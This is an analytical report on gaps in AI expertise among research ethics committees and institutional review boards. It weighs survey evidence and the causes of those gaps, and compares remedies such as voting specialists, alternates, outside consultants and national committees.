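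Funding shortages also make the gap in expertise harder to measure. One committee member said that some protocols wait two or three months for review because funds are short. A committee in that position may struggle with any demanding study, so researchers who interview members about AI cannot easily separate a lack of technical knowledge from a lack of time and staff.

The evidence from the United States and South Africa is less direct. It comes from work cited in *Research ethics and artificial intelligence for global health* (Shaw, Ali and colleagues, 2024), a report on the Global Forum on Bioethics in Research's November 2022 meeting on AI in Cape Town. Rahimzadeh and colleagues argued in 2023 that US ethics boards were unprepared for a federal policy on reviewing plans to manage and share data, including the particular issues that AI raises. In the South African research, committee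 members differed in how well they understood the rules and ethical issues around sharing large health datasets.

Shaw and colleagues give no sample sizes or response rates for this work. It also covers only data handling, which is part of what a reviewer of AI research must understand. A member might know every rule on data sharing and still be unable to tell whether a model was tested fairly. The South African finding is still useful because it points to differences among members, which an average would hide. If their knowledge varies widely, the quality of a review may depend on who reads the protocol.

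### What researchers say about their reviewers

Some researchers, who see ethics committees from the outside, are scathing about them. In *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement*, Amin, Athar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 of the 26 members of a research group in the European Union, which studies how the internet works by methods such as sending test messages to huge numbers of computers or analysing traffic. Like AI research, this work can harm people who never agreed to take part and whom the researchers never meet.

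Several interviewees said ethics boards could not assess such studies. One described a board that was created for a medical faculty and had no computer scientist on it. Its members, the interviewee said, "have no idea what we were talking about". Another said boards consist mostly of doctors, who ask whether anyone will die and approve the study if the answer is no.

One interviewee described a risk that a board had missed. Researchers had tested for internet censorship by making ordinary people's web browsers request blocked sites. The interviewee said that visiting certain sites can carry the death penalty in some countries. The board had looked for the kinds of harm that psychology experiments cause, found none, and raised no objection.

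This is the most specific claim of a missed risk in these surveys and interviews, but it is second-hand. It also doesn't establish whether the board misunderstood the method or thought the danger was outside its remit. More technical expertise would help only in the first case.

The same interviews suggest that specialists also miss risks. One researcher described a scan that overwhelmed a router and cut off everyone who depended on it. Another recalled a doctoral student whose first measurement briefly disconnected the whole institute from the internet. A third doubted that a board could judge risks that measurement researchers themselves find hard to judge. It would therefore be unfair to blame a committee's lack of expertise for harms that a competent specialist would also have failed to foresee from the same protocol.

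AI researchers seem less concerned. *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics* summarises interviews in which some told Samuel and colleagues that review was straightforward because they saw nothing exceptional in the ethics of their projects. If they are right, committees' lack of proficiency in AI does limited harm, because a committee that can review other studies of large data sets can also review theirs.

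However, researchers are not neutral judges of how much scrutiny their own work needs. Shaw and colleagues cite British and Canadian research which found that people who use AI in health research tend to separate ethical issues from social impact, and so define ethical issues too narrowly. For example, a researcher who regards a model's higher error rate for one group of patients as a social issue will naturally find ethics review straightforward.

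### The case that committees know enough

Two reviews of the literature seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics* screened 657 articles, kept 28 published between 2016 and 2021, and concluded that ethics boards are "not equipped enough" to evaluate AI research. But the review included commentaries, editorials and discussion papers as well as studies with data. Agreement among such articles may show only that their authors share an opinion.

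*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 empirical studies from around the world, 16 of them conducted only in the United States. Half were surveys and most of the rest were interview studies, with between 19 and more than 2,000 participants. Of the 21 studies that dealt with scientific expertise, only a minority reported that boards lacked the range of knowledge needed for their work in general. This is the best evidence against the idea that committees are broadly incompetent.

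Tumilty and colleagues concluded that ethics committees generally have sufficient expertise, but this is much weaker evidence about AI research than about research in general. They found that many studies reported problems when the subject was less familiar or more complex, with examples including data science and cutting-edge technologies. Their search ended in February 2022, before LLMs became common research tools. Their conclusion also rests largely on people's assessments of their own boards, which are no more reliable as evidence of sufficient expertise than as evidence of a gap.

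They also found that members who are neither scientists nor employees of the institution mostly focus on the consent form and rely on the scientists' opinion of the rest. When the scientists do not know the field either, nobody else on the committee is likely to make up for it.

Bruce Gordon, who chairs the boards at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, defends the present system in an interview for *Research Ethics Boards/IRBs May Have Gaps in Expertise* (Kusterbeck, 2026). Gordon jokes that a board would need 147 members to have an expert on every possible subject, but says this is unnecessary because review is "not a closed book test". Members can read up on a subject before the meeting, send back a protocol that explains too little, or call in a consultant. Gordon's institution thought it needed a new procedure for emergency research during an Ebola epidemic in West Africa and a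 global pandemic, but then realised that reviewing such research was not fundamentally different from reviewing research in intensive care.

The comparison with intensive care also shows the limits of the argument. Hospital boards usually include people who know intensive care and could recognise familiar risks in the new setting. A board on which nobody has ever evaluated a model lacks that experience and may not know what to look up. Gordon concedes that a small board reviewing ten protocols a year may not know whom to consult. *Institutional Review Board Use of Outside Experts* (2022), a US survey, found that only just over half of boards reported using outside experts.

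AI expertise may not be the most pressing gap, either. Jill Opalesky, who directs the programme that protects research participants at Virginia Commonwealth University, told Kusterbeck that boards most lack people who can speak for participants and their communities, including former prisoners. A board with one free seat might reasonably fill it with such a person before looking for a data scientist.

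Gordon also says that boards are more cautious with any new technology, including AI, until they understand its risks, and that some of the extra precautions later prove unnecessary. Lukaševičienė and colleagues warn that committees with too little knowledge may miss problems or delay good research. The surveys do not measure either effect.

### From reported to tested competence

Researchers can test committee members' knowledge, as they have done on subjects other than AI. *COVID-19 and ethics in action* reports the results of a quiz on reviewing COVID-19 research, taken by about 50 members of African committees. Almost all knew that clinical trials of COVID-19 treatments need participants' consent, but only half answered correctly when asked whether patients alone should sign the consent forms. Only 17% gave the answer marked correct on whether committees should review unproven drugs and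 vaccines for approval, though the question was ambiguous. In Nepal, according to *Effectiveness of a structured teaching program for the improvement of knowledge*, more than a third of the committee members studied did not know that committees include people from outside the institution.

Results like these are a reason to doubt self-assessment, since experienced members can be wrong about basic matters. But even a good quiz on AI would not measure how well committees review AI research. A committee decides as a group, so one member who notices a flaw may be enough. Members who know what bias is may also still fail to spot it in a long protocol.

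Observing committees at work gives more direct evidence of the gap. Lidz and colleagues observed committees at US medical institutions, but they were not studying AI. WHO's account of the study of adolescents' voices does concern AI, and it records no question about the missing comparison group. However, the account covers only one committee, and as a summary it may omit things that members said.

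The gap is hard to measure partly because nobody has agreed on what a good review is. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues screened more than 4,200 titles and abstracts of research on ethics review, kept 198, and found no consensus on how to evaluate ethics review. Tumilty and colleagues note that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since identified a need for measures of the quality and effectiveness of review.

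On the evidence so far, a gap in AI expertise very probably exists. European reviewers and Tanzanian administrators both report one, and Tumilty and colleagues find expertise sufficient in general but make an exception for fields like data science. The size of the gap is unknown. The European figures measure how many people see a problem, and nobody can work out from them how many flawed studies were approved or how many sound ones were delayed.

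A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers would write a protocol for a plausible AI study with about six flaws that a panel of specialists agrees a competent reviewer should find, such as a missing comparison group, recordings of the same person in both the training and the test data, or a promise to delete data after a model has been trained on it. They would send 60 committees this protocol and one for a drug trial with the same number of equally serious flaws, then count how many flaws the committees found in each. A committee that is merely overworked should do badly on both, so a lower score on the AI protocol would point to a lack of AI expertise. Another 60 committees would receive corrected versions of both protocols, to show how often committees object without good reason.

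If 30 of the first 60 committees missed a particular flaw, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 63%, which is narrow enough to distinguish a rare oversight from a common one. The researchers should also ask members beforehand how competent they feel, because comparing those answers with the results would show whether self-ratings like those in the existing surveys reflect actual competence.

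Getting enough committees to take part in a test is feasible. Timmers and colleagues (2020), cited by Lukaševičienė and colleagues, compared how 66 European boards approved a single protocol for an observational study of brain injuries. However, that was a real study, which the boards had to review anyway. Committees that volunteer for a test will probably read more carefully than usual because they know they are being tested, so the results would show their ability to review AI research rather than their usual performance.

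## Why have committees not acquired the expertise?

Committees tend to recruit from the fields whose research they were set up to review. The Common Rule reinforces this by tying members' backgrounds to the research the institution commonly conducts. A hospital that has mostly run drug trials can keep appointing doctors and pharmacists until AI studies become common there. By then, its board may have approved dozens of AI studies without a specialist among its members.

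AI research grew fast enough for that delay to matter. Its share of the world's peer-reviewed publications rose from 1.3% in 2011 to 3.8% in 2019, according to *Looking before we leap*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Many of those publications involved no research on people, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much AI research committees had to review.

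For that report, published in December 2022, the researchers reviewed the literature, held workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private institutions that do AI and data science research, and interviewed eight experts. They covered only Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States, and could not check much of what companies told them. They found six challenges:

- Many committees lack the resources, expertise and training to deal with the risks of AI research.
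- The traditional principles of research ethics come from biomedicine and assume that researchers deal with participants, not with data about them.
- Principles written for AI are still new, and committees do not apply them consistently.
- When several institutions share a study, several committees may review it by different standards.
- Committees review a study before it starts, but many harms appear later or affect society at large.
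- Company committees reveal little about how they work.

Only the first is directly about expertise, but a committee without settled principles for AI will also struggle to tell which experts it needs.

### Unpaid reviewers with little time

Workshop participants told the Ada Lovelace Institute that reviewers often have too little time to consider every ethical issue in a study. They described the work as "free labour" that brings little recognition, and warned that the few people willing and qualified to do it may be overloaded. A committee that recruits one computer scientist will probably send that person every AI protocol, and as the number of AI studies grows, finding a replacement becomes harder.

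WHO also describes many members as volunteers who may lack time even when they have the right expertise. It adds that committees may receive too many studies and that review can become box-ticking. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because WHO's sentence about volunteers is very close to the wording of *Looking before we leap*, and Effy Vayena, who co-chaired WHO's expert group, was consulted for that earlier report.

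Lack of time affects reviews of drug trials too, so it can't be the whole explanation. A doctor on the committee already knows how a drug trial works, but would have to find extra hours to learn how to evaluate a model. Even staff may have to teach themselves. According to Report on Research Compliance (2024), Vanessa McCaffery, an IRB administrator at Cornell University who called herself "kind of the AI nerd on the IRB staff right now," had been learning about AI on her own.

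### Specialists in the wrong places

WHO thinks that committees at institutions that invest heavily in AI may be better placed than government committees in places with little or no AI research. One such institution is Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. When someone at a conference asked about small boards, Donella Comeau, vice chair of the group's IRB, replied that it was developing open-source tools with Harvard, MIT and others because it had so many AI experts within reach.

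A university can employ AI specialists without having them on its ethics committees. Exeter has an institute for data science and AI, yet the Ada Lovelace Institute lists a lack of specialist knowledge, especially on subjects such as AI, among the challenges in the university's ethics review. Part of the reason may be that Exeter spread review across a central ethics committee and 11 others for its colleges and disciplines. Historians, economists and geneticists all use AI now, so almost any of those committees could receive an AI study and need specialist advice. WHO notes that committees do not necessarily communicate well about sharing expertise, even within one institution.

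Small committees may also review too few AI studies to justify recruiting a specialist. In 2022, AI accounted for a little over 4% of all published research. If the same share of protocols involved AI, a committee that reviews ten protocols a year would see an AI study once every two and a half years, while one that reviews 500 would see 20 a year. The real share is probably higher now, but the small committee would still have little reason to reserve a seat for a data scientist. Its members would also have forgotten much of what they learned from one AI study by the time the next arrived.

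### Studies that the full committee never discusses

Members could learn by reviewing AI studies, but American rules keep many of these studies away from them. SACHRP concluded in October 2022 that only a subset of AI research requires review under the Common Rule. It expected boards to class most of that subset as minimal risk and use expedited review. Comeau similarly says that boards treat most AI research like any other research and may class it as minimal risk or exempt. The full board may therefore seldom discuss an AI model.

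Committees also get little feedback. Problems such as bias often appear only late in an AI study, but WHO says that committees often neglect to review ongoing studies because they lack the resources. If a committee never learns that a model it approved went wrong, it has no reason to think it asked the wrong questions.

Some committees may not see a need for technical expertise. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites research by Samuel and colleagues, who found that some committees reviewing AI studies were mainly concerned with data governance, such as privacy, which people saw as requiring no AI-specific skills. This view is mistaken even about privacy, because a computer can match chest X-rays to a patient. A committee that sees its job this way won't look for a specialist, so it won't find out what one would have noticed.

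### What applicants leave out

Many AI researchers have never worked in health research. According to WHO, they may not know what an ethics committee does, or may not realise that their work counts as research on people, for instance when they adapt a large model for local use. Those who do apply for ethics review may describe their work in a way that doesn't help the committee.

Suppose a team writes in its application that it will fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further) on 40,000 clinical notes and report its AUC on a held-out test set (data kept back for testing). A computer scientist would find this summary clear, but it omits which patients the notes describe, whether notes about the same patient are in both the training and the test data, and whether anyone outside the hospital will receive the finished model. A committee without the technical expertise to ask about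 these points depends on the applicant to think of them.

The applicant may also be a doctor who knows ethics review well but has a poor understanding of the software. SACHRP recommended a one-hour online course to boards that shows how easily anyone with the right tools can use machine learning without deep knowledge of coding. It also pointed out that most AI researchers work with data that someone else assembled, so they may be unable to answer when a committee rightly asks whom the data leave out.

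Commercial secrecy makes this worse. "We often don't get complete disclosures to the IRB," Comeau said at the conference covered by Report on Research Compliance, partly because of proprietary concerns. WHO lists information that a committee can hardly do without when reviewing a study, including a language model's error rate, training data and any known security problems. If a company built the tool, the applicant may not have this information either. The board can withhold approval until it receives the information, but it has no authority over the company. Comeau's remark reflects only one person's experience, but it comes from an institution with unusually many AI experts, and boards with less help are unlikely to obtain fuller disclosures.

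### Late and uneven guidance

Good official guidance would save hundreds of committees from separately working out the same questions, which they lack the time to do, although it would not teach anyone to evaluate a model. International bodies have been slow to provide it. WHO says that even the 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki does not fully account for research by digital means. The World Medical Association has only just begun to revise its separate declaration on health databases, last revised in 2016. Most governments have neither written nor updated national guidelines for AI-related health research. India, which did so in 2023, is an exception, and WHO thinks the guidelines help committees that would otherwise be unclear about their role.

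In the United States, the main advice to boards came from SACHRP, which approved *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in July and a second set of recommendations in October. In the second set, SACHRP warned that the existing exemptions predate big data, and that leaving the wider harms of AI to individual institutions could create "a patchwork of inconsistent protections". SACHRP approved this set about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it seems to be the latest federal advice written for boards on reviewing AI studies.

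SACHRP can't update it, because HHS terminated the committee effective March 31, 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that the committee's members were volunteers and that its recent work included AI. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees boards, held a workshop on AI, recorded in *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), but a workshop gives boards nothing to apply. According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group, OHRP shrank in spring 2025 to about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full staffing. The office had little spare capacity even before that. A news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society describes how a single investigation, which began with a participant's suicide reported in 2021, became "all-consuming" for OHRP's compliance division.

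Other federal documents on AI are mostly written for groups other than ethics committees. A list kept by Harvard Catalyst, Harvard's centre for clinical research, includes FDA guidance on medical devices that use AI, but that guidance is mainly for device makers. The University of Maine reports that in June 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, published reminders about appropriate use of AI for grant applicants and researchers. The plan to speed up clinical trials, which HHS announced the same month, supports AI tools for manufacturing advanced therapies. Ropes & Gray's detailed summary of the plan mentions no help for boards that must review AI, although the promised roundtables on IRB reform could take up the subject.

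The European Union has issued more rules and guidance, but it has not told committees how to review an AI study either. WHO notes that the EU's AI Act of 2024 does not specifically address AI-related health research, though its risk categories could help decide which studies need review. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026), a post on techinhsr, a blog for people who work in ethics review, discusses two newer documents. In May 2026 a forum under the European Commission published the third version of its non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research, which contain recommendations for researchers, research organisations and funders, but none for ethics committees. A month earlier, the EU's data protection board opened a consultation on draft guidelines for scientific research. The draft treats ethics review as one sign that research is genuine, but doesn't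 explain how a committee should judge a study that uses AI. The blog promotes its own procedures for such reviews, so it has an interest in pointing out the lack of guidance.

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute called in 2022 for national research bodies such as UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, to write a "Belmont 2.0". The name refers to the Belmont Report, the US statement of ethical principles on which the Common Rule is based.

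American institutions have meanwhile written their own rules, which differ in what they cover. Marymount University requires board review of any research that uses AI, whether or not it involves human subjects. An engineer there who trains a model to find cracks in photographs of bridges must apply to the board, which will spend time on the application even though it will probably declare the project exempt. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* covers only research on people, and excludes a team's use of AI for tasks such as drafting the protocol. NC State University also limits its guidance to research with human subjects.

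Institutions are still issuing their own guidance. The University of Kentucky announced new resources on AI for human research in March 2026 and sample wording for consent forms in May. To avoid duplicating this work, a group of 15 institutions is writing shared guidance and checklists with PRIM&R, a professional association for people who work in research ethics. The group started because it had found no adequate guidance for boards.

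### What a committee can change by itself

Some of these causes are within a committee's power to remove, at least in part. Others need money or new rules.

| Cause | What the committee can do | What needs money or new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Members come from familiar fields | Propose a specialist for the next free seat | A requirement to include one |
| Reviewers are unpaid and short of time | Very little | Paid time for members, fees for outside experts |
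| Specialists work elsewhere | Ask another committee for a contact | A funded pool of experts that many committees share |
| The full board rarely discusses AI studies | Send some to a full meeting and ask researchers to report problems later | Narrower exemptions |
| Applications leave out essential facts | Return them with questions | A duty on companies to disclose how they built and tested a tool |
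| Guidance is late and inconsistent | Adopt a good local policy from another institution | National guidance, and staff to keep it current |

Most steps a committee can take alone require more time from the same volunteers. Returning an incomplete application takes the least time because the applicant then does most of the work, but members still have to recognise that something is missing. Sending more studies to full meetings would give members experience but also lengthen agendas, and an overloaded committee may not have the time.

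Funding would therefore make several of the other steps easier. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute urged institutions and funders to pay for staff time and outside experts, and asked the British government to set aside funds for ethics committees. In 2026 WHO still reported that committees lack the resources to consult outside experts.

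## Would adding data scientists or outside experts close the gap?

Adding a specialist would narrow the gap for every study the specialist reads, but getting the right studies to that person is harder. A committee can give a specialist a seat and a vote, keep a list of substitute members and call on them by subject, or consult an outside expert, who advises but doesn't vote. A government can also set up one specialised committee for the whole country, or share one with neighbouring countries.

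| Way | Main cost | Suits | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting member | Unpaid hours at every meeting, whether or not AI is on the agenda | Committees that review AI studies regularly | One person ends up responsible for everything to do with AI |
| Alternates called by subject | Training for people who seldom serve | Large institutions with several committees | Nobody calls the alternate, or the rules prevent the swap |
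| Outside expert without a vote | A fee or a favour, and some delay | Committees that rarely see AI studies | The committee doesn't notice that it needs one |
| National or regional committee | Staff, money and new rules | Countries with little AI research | Queues, and weak knowledge of local conditions |

### A seat and a vote

The formal procedure for appointing a member is simple. At Florida State University, the candidate submits a form and a CV, the board's staff interview them to assess their suitability and availability, and a university official appoints them for a renewable three-year term. Training takes longer, and Jill Opalesky of Virginia Commonwealth University described it to Kusterbeck as "a rigorous process" that takes commitment.

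Emory University's IRB already has such a reviewer. Huang, an AI expert who has reviewed for the IRB since 2016, gives advice to research teams in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (2026). Huang is a professor of radiology who also has posts in biomedical informatics and biomedical engineering. A count of members by department, like the one for Ohio State, would list Huang under radiology and miss the AI expertise.

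A specialist who is a voting member attends full meetings, and so may notice AI in a study that nobody has labelled as AI research. Expedited studies never reach those meetings, so the chair should send any that involve AI to the specialist.

Whether it is worthwhile to give a specialist a seat on the board depends on how many studies the board reviews. On a board that meets monthly and reviews ten protocols a year, a specialist would attend 36 meetings in a three-year term. Even if a fifth of the protocols involved AI, only six protocols in that term would need the specialist, so most of the meetings would waste the specialist's time. At the same rate, a board that reviews 500 protocols a year would receive about two AI studies a week, which is too many for one volunteer, so it would need several specialists.

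### Whom to recruit, and what to ask

Harvard Catalyst's *Educational Resources* include a guide to recruiting an AI specialist. It covers qualifications, ways of finding candidates, questions for evaluating them and advice on introducing them to the work. Under the guide, boards can add a member or use an outside expert, depending on the research they review. A companion guide describes the specialist's job, which would be to help the board assess algorithmic bias, how well people can interpret a model, the use of synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and decisions people make with the help of AI. The board might also want advice on using AI tools in its own work.

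The specialist needs experience testing models on data about people. A strong record in machine learning does not guarantee this, since a researcher can spend years making training faster without ever checking whether a model works on another hospital's patients. The specialist must also be able to explain a problem in a few minutes, in terms a member of the public can follow, because the rest of the board has to vote on it.

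A board would learn more about candidates from a short exercise than from their CVs. The board could give them the proposal to detect depression from 25 teenagers' voices and ask what is wrong with it. A good candidate would soon notice that it lacks a comparison group, and the board could then ask the candidate to explain in ordinary language why that matters. The board should also find out which kinds of AI study the candidate would not feel able to review, and which researchers and companies the candidate works with.

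IT staff are probably easier to recruit than AI researchers, and Harvard Catalyst has a short guide to bringing them onto boards, *Providing IT expertise to the IRB*. They can help assess the safety of the technology that researchers use, for example whether a server is suitable for storing recordings of psychiatric patients. But many would be no better than a doctor at judging whether 25 voices are enough.

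Even a well-chosen specialist will know only part of the field. Someone who evaluates models that read scans may never have tested a chatbot. Pahlevan-Ibrekic, Sokolchik and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance for Ethics Committees Reviewing AI and DV*, a draft by contributors from four countries, go further and list five groups of people whom a committee needs:

- engineers or methodologists who understand the models in the study;
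- ethicists who can recognise risks beyond a committee's usual remit;
- privacy officers and lawyers;
- clinicians, health data specialists and administrators who know the problem that the AI is supposed to solve;
- social scientists, patients' representatives and lay people.

Most hospital committees already have members from several of these groups, so this demand is more manageable than it looks for a board of five. They usually lack an engineer or methodologist. Much of what that person would check applies to all kinds of AI, such as whether the test data are separate from the training data and whether the test group resembles the people on whom the tool will be used. A specialist in medical images can check a chatbot for these too, and will recognise sooner than a doctor when the board needs someone else.

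Members of another hospital committee may have some of the missing knowledge. Pahlevan-Ibrekic and colleagues want a hospital's health IT committee, or a similar body, to review any project to put an AI tool into use there. The project's plan should explain how staff will detect model drift, which is a decline in performance as patients or medical practice change, and who has the authority to switch the tool off. An ethics committee could ask the health IT committee's members for advice on research too. They know the hospital's systems, though they may be more eager than an outsider to see a new tool succeed.

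### Alternates called by subject

Bruce Gordon of the University of Nebraska Medical Center says some boards draw on a very large group of members and put together a board "on the fly" to suit the protocols under review. In principle, a computer scientist could stay on the list, attend only when an AI study comes up, and still vote, so a seat wouldn't be wasted at other meetings.

US regulations do not mention alternates. FDA guidance from 1998, quoted in NIH's *Criteria for Selection and Use of Alternate Members*, allows them if the board has written procedures for appointing and using them. The roster should identify the member or members each alternate can replace, and the alternate's qualifications should be comparable to theirs. UNMC's *IRB Member Selection and Appointment*, the policy at Gordon's university, lets an alternate replace a member for a whole meeting or at any point during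 it, so a specialist could serve for a single protocol.

Because alternates must have qualifications comparable to those of the members they replace, a board can't easily use them to add expertise it lacks. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on Alternate IRB Members* lets members of any of its boards stand in on another board for someone in the same area of expertise. Under that rule, an AI specialist could replace only another AI specialist, so at least one board would already need to have one. The University of Pittsburgh's *IRB Committee Membership* is less strict. It requires only that physicians replace physicians and nonphysician scientists replace other nonphysician scientists, which would presumably let a computer scientist sit in for a psychologist.

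If a computer scientist took the psychologist's place on the board for a study, the psychologist would have no vote on it. That would be a bad exchange for a trial of a chatbot that treats anxiety. The board would do better to keep the psychologist and invite the computer scientist as an outside expert.

Alternates also take more work than they seem to. Johns Hopkins gives alternates who aren't already members the same training as members, and somebody has to keep the list up to date. An institution like Gordon's, with five boards of 10 to 25 members each and many alternates, can spread that work, but a college with one small board probably can't.

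### Experts without a vote

US ethics review has allowed for outside consultants since it began. In 1966, the Surgeon General's policy on research with human subjects let institutions use staff, consultants or both for the review. Since 1974, federal rules have let boards invite outside experts, who cannot vote. *Institutional Review Board Use of Outside Experts*, an article that shares its main title with the US survey, includes these texts and rules from other countries.

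China likewise allows consultants but gives them no vote. Australia's 2007 guidelines are firmer because they make the institution responsible for ensuring that its committee has access to the expertise it needs, from outside if necessary. Under Canada's 2010 policy, an institution should change its board's membership if the board regularly needs the same kind of adviser. A committee could apply this to AI by counting how often it consults an AI expert over a year, then deciding whether to offer that expert a seat.

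The chair is usually the first to decide whether a study needs an outside expert. Under one institution's *IRB Use of Consultants*, the chair checks every meeting's agenda for such studies, and the board can still ask for an expert during the review. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Using Consultants for IRB Reviews*, updated in January 2026, lists reasons to consult. One is the need for someone who can judge whether a research design is scientifically valid, which would have been enough to justify consulting an expert on the voice study.

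The best figures on how often boards use outside experts come from the national survey *Institutional Review Board Use of Outside Experts*, which had a response rate of 18.4%. Of those who replied, 55.4% said that their institution's board used outside experts, and 95% of these users did so occasionally each year but less than once a month. The most common reason, cited by 69.6%, was to obtain scientific expertise that the members lacked. To find an expert, 83.3% turned to someone they already knew. Few sought help from a community advisory board, which could speak for the people a study affects. Of the users, 91.5% thought that outside experts had improved the review process overall.

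So few boards replied that the share using outside experts is very uncertain. The true figure would be about 10% if none of the boards that did not reply used them, and about 92% if all of those boards did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have worked with outside experts may well have been more willing to answer questions about them.

None of these percentages is specific to AI, and the survey appeared in 2022, before most research with LLMs. As a rough guide, though, a board that consults less than once a month does so at most 11 times a year across all subjects. If it receives 20 AI studies a year, has no AI specialist among its members and consults on one study at a time, it must decide at least nine of them without technical advice. The survey can't show whether that does any harm. Some of those studies will be simple, and a board may consult rarely because it has little need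 to or because it fails to notice when it should.

The 91.5% figure is encouraging, but it comes from people judging their own boards' choice. They may have valued the reassurance as much as the advice. Giving deliberately flawed protocols to some boards with an outside expert and others without one would provide stronger evidence.

Committees could consult outside experts more often. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* describes the committee of a tropical medicine faculty at Mahidol University in Thailand, which sent about four studies a month to outside reviewers even though its two panels already had 28 members. That committee was evidently willing to ask for help routinely, but one busy committee is little evidence about the rest.

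### Knowing when to ask

No board can have experts in every speciality, and Gordon argues that it doesn't need them. "We are experts in the core ethical principles," Gordon told Kusterbeck, and a consultant can explain the rest. On this view, the details of a study matter less than the process, which is always to check that the risks are as low as possible and reasonable in relation to the benefits.

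Gordon also inspects other boards for accrediting agencies, and asks them how they would review a trial in paediatric neuro-ophthalmology, a rare speciality, if no member practised it. The right answer is to bring in a consultant, from outside the community if necessary.

This is a sound answer for that trial, because anyone who read its title would know which expert to call. AI studies can be harder to recognise. Suppose a hospital tests whether telephone calls from nurses keep discharged patients from returning, and software chooses which patients to call. The board would probably treat this as a nursing study. If the software predicts cost as a stand-in for need, like the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, it may pass over the sickest Black patients. A board that has never heard of this problem has no reason to look for a consultant, even if it understands ethical principles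 well.

Gordon's other suggestion, that members read up on a subject before the meeting, faces the same difficulty, and members may not be in the habit of doing so. For *Librarian IRB Participation* (2026), Lombard emailed 385 members of US boards and received 29 replies. Twenty said that their board did not evaluate the quality of an application's literature review, and some regarded doing so as overreach. The response rate of 7.5% makes this very weak evidence, and some respondents said that other scientists check the literature before or alongside the board's review. Still, a member who doesn't examine the research that an applicant cites is unlikely to look for more.

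A committee needs a little technical knowledge before it can use an expert, but not every member needs to have it. An administrator who reads every application could learn to spot software that was trained on data and influences what happens to participants. At the University of Pittsburgh, the board postpones its review of research on vulnerable groups if nobody with relevant knowledge and experience can attend. The same rule for AI studies above a certain level of risk would stop a busy board from going ahead without help. It would also delay research wherever experts are scarce, so the threshold should not be too low.

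### Deference and conflicts of interest

Once a specialist joins the discussion, the other members may stop thinking about the parts of a proposal they find difficult. Tumilty and colleagues found that lay members already rely on the scientists for most things beyond the consent form. On a committee of ten, a single AI specialist could end up making the decision alone, despite formally having only one vote.

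A committee can be considerably more likely to miss a flaw when one reviewer defers to another. Suppose two reviewers each have a 70% chance of finding a particular flaw. If they work independently, there is a 91% chance that at least one of them will find it. If the second trusts the first, the chance remains 70%. The Thai committee assigns two or three main reviewers to every protocol. A board with only one AI specialist could pair that person with a statistician or a doctor who reads the study separately.

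It is sensible for lay members to defer to experts on technical points such as confidence intervals, but the whole board should decide which risks are acceptable. Denying outside experts a vote helps keep their technical findings separate from that decision. Canada's policy makes the separation explicit by letting the board choose whether to take an adviser's input into account in its final decision. But members who can't follow the advice have no good grounds for rejecting it, so a written report in plain language is worth insisting on.

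Local specialists are also likely to know the applicant. In a small department, the only person who can evaluate a model may share a grant with the researcher who built it, or compete with that researcher for the next one. *IRB membership* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars board members with conflicting interests, so a board's only AI specialist would have to withdraw from reviewing any study from the specialist's own laboratory. Its paragraph on outside experts contains no such bar, so each institution would have to write its own. The survey gives them good reason to do so, since it found that most boards turn to someone they already know.

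Financial ties can also create conflicts of interest. Medical Xpress (2015) describes a 2005 survey in which more than a third of IRB members had some financial relationship with companies. Most respondents did not think such ties improperly influenced decisions, but many did not know their institution's rules on disclosing them. The survey is old and was not about AI, but boards that recruit AI specialists should still expect some candidates to have worked for the companies whose tools they would review.

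Two universities could reduce these problems by reviewing each other's AI studies. The reviewer would be less likely to know the applicant personally, but could still be a rival, and would see unpublished work early. Asking reviewers for specific, checkable answers limits the harm a rival can do, because it is much harder to give a false answer about whether the test data include patients from the training data than to dismiss a competitor's project as weak.

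### One committee for a whole country

Adding data scientists or outside experts doesn't help much where there are hardly any to recruit. In July 2026, WHO suggested that countries with relatively little AI-related health research could set up a national committee to review it, or join with neighbouring countries in a regional one. National authorities would have to create the committee, pay for it and decide whether researchers apply to it directly or local committees refer studies to it.

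Ethiopia already does something similar in other fields. In *Composition and capacity of Institutional Review Boards*, an interview study from Addis Ababa, a member of a university board said that genetic studies and clinical trials sometimes go on to a national committee, which confirms the ethical approval. This gives difficult studies a second review but adds a step. If AI studies followed the same route, local committees would still have to recognise which ones to send.

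The main advantage of a national committee is experience. If each of Tanzania's 17 registered committees received three AI studies a year, none would learn much from them, but a national committee would review all 51, about one a week. IFP, a US think tank, makes the same argument for independent review boards, which work for many institutions. A university board may see a certain kind of complex trial once a year, while an independent board can review hundreds. IFP adds that independent boards are less exposed to pressure from a university's leaders or powerful researchers, but that they compete on speed and service. That competition may not encourage them to ask difficult questions, and a publicly funded national committee would not have to compete for customers.

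The weakness of WHO's proposal is that a national committee in a country with little AI research would have to recruit from the same few specialists, many of whom may have helped design the studies. A regional committee could draw on more people and avoid conflicts of interest more easily, but the countries would have to agree on common rules. It would also know less about local conditions, such as whether a rural clinic has the electricity and internet connection that a diagnostic tool needs. A local committee could continue to assess those conditions while the regional committee assesses the model.

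As a cheaper first step, existing committees could consult one another. WHO recommends local, national and regional networks for this purpose. A committee in a small hospital could ask an experienced one to read a protocol, without waiting for a new law. The experienced committee would need some compensation, since its members are probably volunteers too.

Any specialised committee also needs a definition of AI research that keeps its workload manageable. WHO expects that AI may eventually become largely unexceptional in health research. A committee created to review AI studies would then have to take on most health research or turn much of it away, and local committees would again need their own people who can evaluate a model.

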